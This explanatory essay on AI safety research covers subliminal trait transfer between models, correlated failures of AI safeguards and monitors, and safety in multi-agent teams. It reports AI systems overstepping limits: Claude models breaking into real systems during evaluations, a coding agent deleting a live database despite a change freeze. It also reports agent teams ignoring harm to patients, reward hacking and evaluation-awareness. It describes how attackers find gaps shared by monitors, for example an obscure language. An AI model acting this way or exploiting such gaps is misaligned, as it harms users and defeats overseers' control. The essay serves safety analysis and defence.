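A student model can avoid some of its teacher's mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained 12 combinations of a weak teacher and a stronger student on 15 tasks. On questions that the teacher got wrong but the student could have answered correctly if it had trained on the right answers, the students still got about 72% right. They also improved more on tasks where their original mistakes differed from the teacher's. A student's existing knowledge can therefore protect it against a poor teacher, at least on questions with definite answers.

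But some traits can pass through data that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing more than numbers and separators, then train a student model on the rest, in which no reader could find the preference. In some cases, the student then names cats much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

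Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences and several animals, and found the effect fragile. It depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common shortcut that trains a small addition to the weights instead of changing all of them. The effect was strongest when this addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, under Qwen's default system prompt, the figure rose to as much as 50.4% in tests with the same prompt, but only to about 13% with no system prompt. When training and testing both used a ChatGPT system prompt, the figure reached 97.9%. This sensitivity makes the effect an unreliable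 way to pass on a trait, but also easy to miss, because a test with the wrong prompt would show almost nothing.

A trait probably transfers more easily from a teacher model to a student model when both share a base model. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the trait corresponds to a particular direction in the teacher's internal activity, and unrelated text from the teacher carries traces of that direction. A student with the same internal organisation can pick up those traces more readily than a different model.

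Using different base models does not rule out the transfer of traits, however. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 teacher–student pairs. Some pairs differed in size, architecture and original training text. The models were mostly small, and a preference for bears is harmless, so the result does not show that a serious fault would spread as easily.

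Testing the student for the teacher's trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours in five models, each paired with a student from the same base model. Students also picked up related preferences, which often grew more than the preference the researchers had given the teacher.

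## Whether AI safeguards with a common origin count as redundant

Many safeguards around a deployed AI model are AI models themselves, and some belong to the same family as the model they check.

### What deployed safeguards share

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Building safeguards for Claude* that its detection systems rely on classifiers, which are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to spot particular violations of its rules. A 2025 Anthropic document describes two layers of these classifiers. One blocks harmful requests and answers in real time. The other is more powerful, works offline and looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The classifiers therefore belong to the same model family as the model they guard, though members of a family may share a whole base model or only their developer's data and methods.

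The layers also share training data. A clause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ConductAtlas reproduces, commits the company to updating its classifiers with data from its other safeguards, including offline monitoring and tests by outside attackers. This is sensible, because an attack that one layer catches can be used to train the others. But an attack that every layer misses never enters the data, and the layers may become more alike with each update.

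Some newer monitors depend on the guarded model even more directly, because they read its internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to turn a snapshot of this activity into a written description and another to reconstruct the snapshot from the description. Both start as copies of the model under study. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model was treating a situation as a test without mentioning it in its output. Starting from a copy is natural, but the copy might be bad at describing whatever the original represents badly.

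Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. But they are becoming more necessary, because models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports this of Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If evidence of misbehaviour no longer appears in the text, every monitor that reads only the text will miss it, whichever company built the monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

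Shared serving software has already caused a common-mode failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), drawing on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious traffic, so nothing reached the people and systems that might have noticed. A classifier from a different company would also have failed if the same setting had controlled it.

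Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but the search relied on another Claude model, and staff would not have seen any conversation it failed to flag.

Developers sometimes switch off one layer of safeguards on purpose and so depend more on the others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security evaluations. The models were deliberately running without their cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment, which should have contained them, let them reach the internet.

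### The argument against full credit

The comparison with flight computers leads to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Layers multiply protection only if their failures are not strongly linked.
2. Units that run identical software fail together on a design fault.
3. Safeguards with common code, data or model lineage resemble identical software in this respect.
4. Developers should therefore credit such safeguards with much less protection than they would get by multiplying the failure rates.

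### How much a second monitor adds

Suppose that two monitors each miss 5% of harmful cases, and that a case gets through only if both miss it. If *p* is the miss rate and φ is the correlation between the monitors' misses, then

P(both miss) = p² + φ × p(1 − p).

| Correlation between misses | Both monitors miss | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 95% |
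| 0.1 | 0.7% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 1 (identical) | 5% | 0% |

If the two monitors' misses have a correlation of even 0.1, nearly three times as many harmful cases get through as with independent monitors. At a correlation of 0.5, about ten times as many get through.

Correlated layers can still be worth having. At a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor catches almost half of what the first one misses, which may well justify its cost. But the 0.25% figure doesn't apply to such a pair, because it assumes the monitors' misses are independent. A developer could get the same benefit by reducing a single monitor's miss rate from 5% to 2.6%, and should compare the cost of that with the cost of running two.

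A pair of similar monitors provides less protection than an independent pair, but it also blocks fewer harmless requests. Suppose each monitor flags 1% of harmless requests and a flag from either one blocks the request. Independent monitors would block about 2% of harmless requests, monitors whose false alarms have a correlation of 0.5 would block 1.5%, and identical monitors would block 1%.

### Copies that do not always give the same answer

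Flight 501 is strong evidence that identical copies of software fail together when the fault is in the design. AI models are a partial exception, because two runs of the same model on the same input can differ. If a model detects a certain kind of attack 70% of the time, and the runs are independent, two runs will both miss it 9% of the time. But if the model never detects that kind of attack, ten runs will all miss it.

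Running a copy again therefore helps with borderline cases, but not with cases the model consistently misses. Restarting a program similarly helps with faults that depend on a rare combination of events. In the forecasting experiment described earlier, ten copies of a model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

### Whether a common origin means common failures

The claim that related safeguards resemble identical software is the weakest part of the argument. Ariane 5's two SRIs did the same job with the same program, whereas a guard classifier labels text and the chatbot it guards writes answers. A user who presents a dangerous request as part of a novel may therefore get past one and not the other, even if both started from the same base model. But if the request is in a code or a language that the base model handled poorly, both may fail to recognise it.

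Most of the evidence for shared errors comes from models answering the same questions or grading answers, so it does not measure how often a guard and the model it guards fail together. A more relevant experiment put two different defences into the same model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to keep models from giving out biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data with documents about such topics removed. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. They compared filtering with circuit-breaking, a later training step that scrambles the model's internal processing of text on the unwanted topic. They tested the models with questions about related but harmless knowledge.

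| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit-breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model further on biology papers | Largely resists | Fails | Largely resists |
| Give the model a text that contains the answer | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Train it further, then give it the text | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Filtering still worked after 10,000 steps of further training, more than ten times as many as existing defences added after the main training had withstood. Circuit-breaking quickly stopped working under further training, even on unrelated encyclopedia articles. But filtering only kept the model from learning dangerous information, so the model could still use such information when it was given in a prompt. Circuit-breaking helped with that problem.

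The two defences shared all of the model's weights but had different gaps because they worked in different ways, so safeguards with a common origin do not necessarily share the same failures. Littlewood and Miller's theory predicts that diversity helps most in this situation.

The last row shows the limit of this protection. Each defence had a gap, and an attacker could presumably use further training to remove circuit-breaking and then supply the text that filtering had kept out. Good results against each attack separately did not predict the result against both in sequence. The attacker must be able to retrain the model, which is easy if the developer has published the weights and harder if not.

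O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on deliberately false biology as an added layer of protection. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often weakened the protection from filtering by raising the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics. They suspect that the text made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them guess the answers.

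Dung and Mai used reasoning rather than experiment to look for shared weaknesses across a wider range of methods. They considered seven ways of making a model behave well and seven conditions under which such methods might fail. Five of the methods are the most practical with current models. In human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that rate better. In AI feedback, another model does the rating. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter patterns of internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.

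| Condition that could cause failure | Human feedback | AI feedback and weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not pay the cost of safety | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model learns early in training to feign good behaviour | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | No |
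| Training on a narrow bad task spoils behaviour in general | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training turns dangerous in new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three methods have almost the same weaknesses and are the cheapest to use. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on methods like these is highly risky. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general model.

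The other two methods would depart further from current practice. One is a proposed "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. The other is iterated amplification, in which a person repeatedly divides hard tasks into parts that weaker models can do. The table lists few weaknesses for either method, but both would cost a lot or perform worse.

Dung and Mai acknowledge that these judgements are rough. For example, they mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their table but warn of both in the text. A shared "yes" means only that each method has some chance of failing under that condition, not that both will fail in the same model. Dung and Mai left monitoring out of the analysis but consider it a promising addition because it differs so much from training.

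Both studies suggest that developers should look at how safeguards work as well as where they come from. A shared base model is a reason to suspect that safeguards will fail together, and a much stronger one when they also use the same method to do the same task.

### When somebody looks for the common gap

The flight cases understate the danger of a shared weakness because nobody was trying to exploit one. A fault in flight software causes a failure only when a particular input triggers it, and Ariane 5's trajectory happened to produce the input that exposed the weakness in its SRIs. An attacker can keep trying different approaches until both safeguards fail, then reuse whatever worked and tell others about it. A misbehaving model might also find what its monitor tends to miss, particularly if the two had similar training.

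Suppose again that two monitors each miss 50 of 1,000 harmful cases. They both miss all 20 cases written in one obscure language, and their other 30 misses are unrelated. Only about 21 cases, or 2.1%, get past both monitors. But that rate assumes an ordinary mix of cases, and an attacker who discovers the language can use it in every attempt and get through every time.

Safeguards with common training can also be vulnerable to the same attacks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) considers software companies that use AI models to write code, defend it and test it for weaknesses. Inputs designed to fool one model often fool others with a similar structure. If an attacker plants harmful examples in public training data, the same examples can teach one model to write insecure code and another to accept it. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine AI models,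 which found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable. The models came from several companies but made broadly the same coding errors.

A developer can partly compensate for shared weaknesses in its safeguards by updating its classifiers once it discovers an attack, whereas nobody could repair Ariane 5's SRIs in flight. Fast detection is therefore valuable. The setting that turned off Anthropic's logging mattered as much as the loss of blocking because, without the log, the company would have had little chance of noticing an attack and correcting the weakness.

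### Measuring the link

Developers can test AI safeguards on many more cases than they can flight software. AI safeguards also fail much more often, so it takes much less testing to reveal a correlation between their failures. In 1,000 harmful cases, the two monitors with 5% miss rates would both miss about three if they were independent and 26 if their correlation were 0.5. With a few thousand test cases, a developer can estimate the correlation directly instead of guessing at it from the monitors' origins.

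Developers can now produce such cases in large numbers. Anthropic used to rely heavily on bug bounties, in which hundreds of people earned rewards for finding jailbreaks. In October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met its goal of building an internal method that finds at least as much as all those participants combined. It compared an automated system with the bounties it had run from April to September for its biological weapons classifiers. But if such a system uses a model from the same family as the classifiers, it may miss some of the same gaps.

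Ghanem proposes a way to measure how closely a builder and a checker are linked, which applies Littlewood and Miller's formula to two different jobs. Mistakes get past both more often than independence predicts if the checker tends to miss them on the same tasks where the builder tends to make them. To estimate the strength of the link, Ghanem compares two miss rates:

ratio = (checker's miss rate on the builder's mistakes) / (its miss rate on mistakes from elsewhere).

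A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and a higher ratio means they are linked. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 100 of which contain a flaw. A reviewing model misses 5% of flaws that people planted but 20% of the first model's own flaws. Twenty flawed programs get through instead of the five expected if the failures were independent, so the ratio is 4.

A high ratio does not prove that common lineage is responsible, because a good programmer's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, whoever does the checking. If a reviewer from another company misses 4% of the planted flaws and 12% of the builder's, its ratio is also 3, so most of the excess probably comes from the flaws themselves. Ghanem's plan would allow this comparison because it tests the same builder with related models, models from other companies and conventional software tools.

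Ghanem has not yet run the experiment, but predicts that related pairs of models will have ratios above 1, especially for mistakes of meaning rather than form, and that whether the models come from different companies will be a poor guide to the ratio. Besides training data and ancestry, two companies' models can share the surrounding tools and prompts, or the specification they check the work against. Ghanem also recommends repeating the measurement whenever either model changes, and keeping the test cases secret so that attackers cannot prepare for them.

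The same method applies to human reviewers. People learn from different experience than models do, so their mistakes should differ more, but they can lose this advantage by reading the model's output first. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. The remedy is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the model's output.

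Measurement covers only the kinds of case that testers include. If two monitors never fail together in 3,000 harmful cases, their joint miss rate is probably below 0.1% for cases like those, but it could be 100% for an attack that nobody has thought of. The Ariane project had the same difficulty when it reasoned about Ariane 5 from Ariane 4's flights.

Developers could therefore claim the joint miss rate they have measured for known kinds of attack. For unknown kinds, they could count safeguards with a known common weakness as one, as is the practice for spacecraft parts that share a power supply. This weakens the original conclusion slightly, because developers can claim whatever protection a good test has demonstrated. They still should not assume that related safeguards multiply their protection.

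### When each agent leaves safety to the others

Adding a layer can also change how well the existing layers work. Garman suspected that the BFS had eased the pressure on PASS's developers. Nobody could test this, but researchers can run an equivalent comparison with AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at meeting business goals but worse at following ethical rules. Agents concentrated on their own part of the work and overlooked the wider rules, and agents that behaved well failed to correct those that did not.

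Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient.

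In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model as the manager. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for two other recent models, but only five and one for the remaining two. In another task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing one agent, or a team on one task, therefore did not reliably predict how a team would behave on another task.

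The team members were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program and discover that it would harm patients. When they did discover the harm, they were less likely to try to fix it and more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to somebody else. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team in the sepsis task. After Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to four points. This diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the gap in the news task.

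Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The best results came from making one coder responsible for overall safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. This brought teams close to the level of a single agent in nearly every case, although one model remained eight points behind in the news task.

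All the agents in each team ran on the same model, so the study cannot show whether reviewers from another model family would have done better. But the coder in charge of safety also ran on that model, and it did help, so the shared model cannot be the only reason the reviews failed. The agents could find the problem, but the way the work was divided gave them little reason to look for it.

The results cover only Claude models and a few artificial tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues had a Claude model read the transcripts and record who had tested or ignored what. They told it how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its judgements, though it had to support each judgement with a quotation.

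The benefit of redundancy can disappear if each layer is less effective because another exists. Suppose a single monitor misses 5% of harmful cases, but two monitors with overlapping duties each miss 10% because their developers tuned them less carefully. If the two monitors fail independently, together they miss 1%, which is still better than the single monitor. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 5.5%, which is slightly worse than the single monitor.

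### A simpler safeguard of another kind

The BFS did less than PASS and worked differently. The closest equivalent for an AI system is probably a fixed limit on what it can do, enforced by ordinary software. The limit could, for example, block an agent's internet access or cap its spending. It shares no training data with the model, and prompts can't override it.

Ghanem gives the example of an AI coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025, although its instructions had declared a freeze on changes. The company recovered the data from a saved copy. The agent's makers responded by automatically separating test data from live data, making changes easier to undo, and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These measures don't depend on the agent following its instructions. Anthropic likewise lists isolated environments and code change reviews among its protections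 for internal use, alongside monitoring by AI models.

A limit on actions also avoids some of the BFS's difficulties. It can apply from the start, whereas the Shuttle's crew had to notice a failure and hand over control in time. The BFS also had to fly the vehicle, but a safeguard for an AI system often only has to stop the system. For example, a chatbot can refuse a request, and a coding agent can wait for a person. This will not work if the AI system controls something that cannot safely stop.

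The main weakness of fixed rules is their limited coverage. As Ghanem points out, tools that check programs by such rules cannot detect whether a program lets the wrong person see a file, because that depends on what its owner intended. A rule can stop an agent from deleting a database, but it cannot easily separate a dangerous biology answer from a textbook one. The simplest filter that O'Brien and colleagues tried removed every training document with at least two words from a list, including many harmless documents. An AI model compiled the list, so even a keyword filter can inherit a model's omissions.

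Probes, which are small classifiers that look for a particular pattern in a model's internal activity, offer a compromise. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect reward hacking, in which a model earns credit by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored, and that they are efficient enough to run in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has an interest in the result. A probe can catch something that never appears in the model's text, so it complements a monitor that reads the text. But it depends on the guarded model producing the pattern, and retraining the model may change that pattern.

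Another possibility is a separate AI model built for oversight. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan at the research organisation Transluce to train one on a large collection of experiments on the model it will oversee. The overseer would have a different job and much different training data, and it could judge meaning in ways that a fixed rule cannot. However, it would not be simple, and it may still share some ancestry with the model it oversees if Transluce starts from an existing base model.

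When the harm is an action, such as deleting data or breaking into a computer, a fixed limit deserves more credit as a second layer than another model from the same family. If the limit fails, the cause is likely to be a bad rule or configuration, which engineers can inspect directly. Preventing harmful information or advice requires a person or a model that understands the text, and developers will probably have to keep using AI models to check AI models. How much credit they can claim for the second model will depend on testing each pair together.
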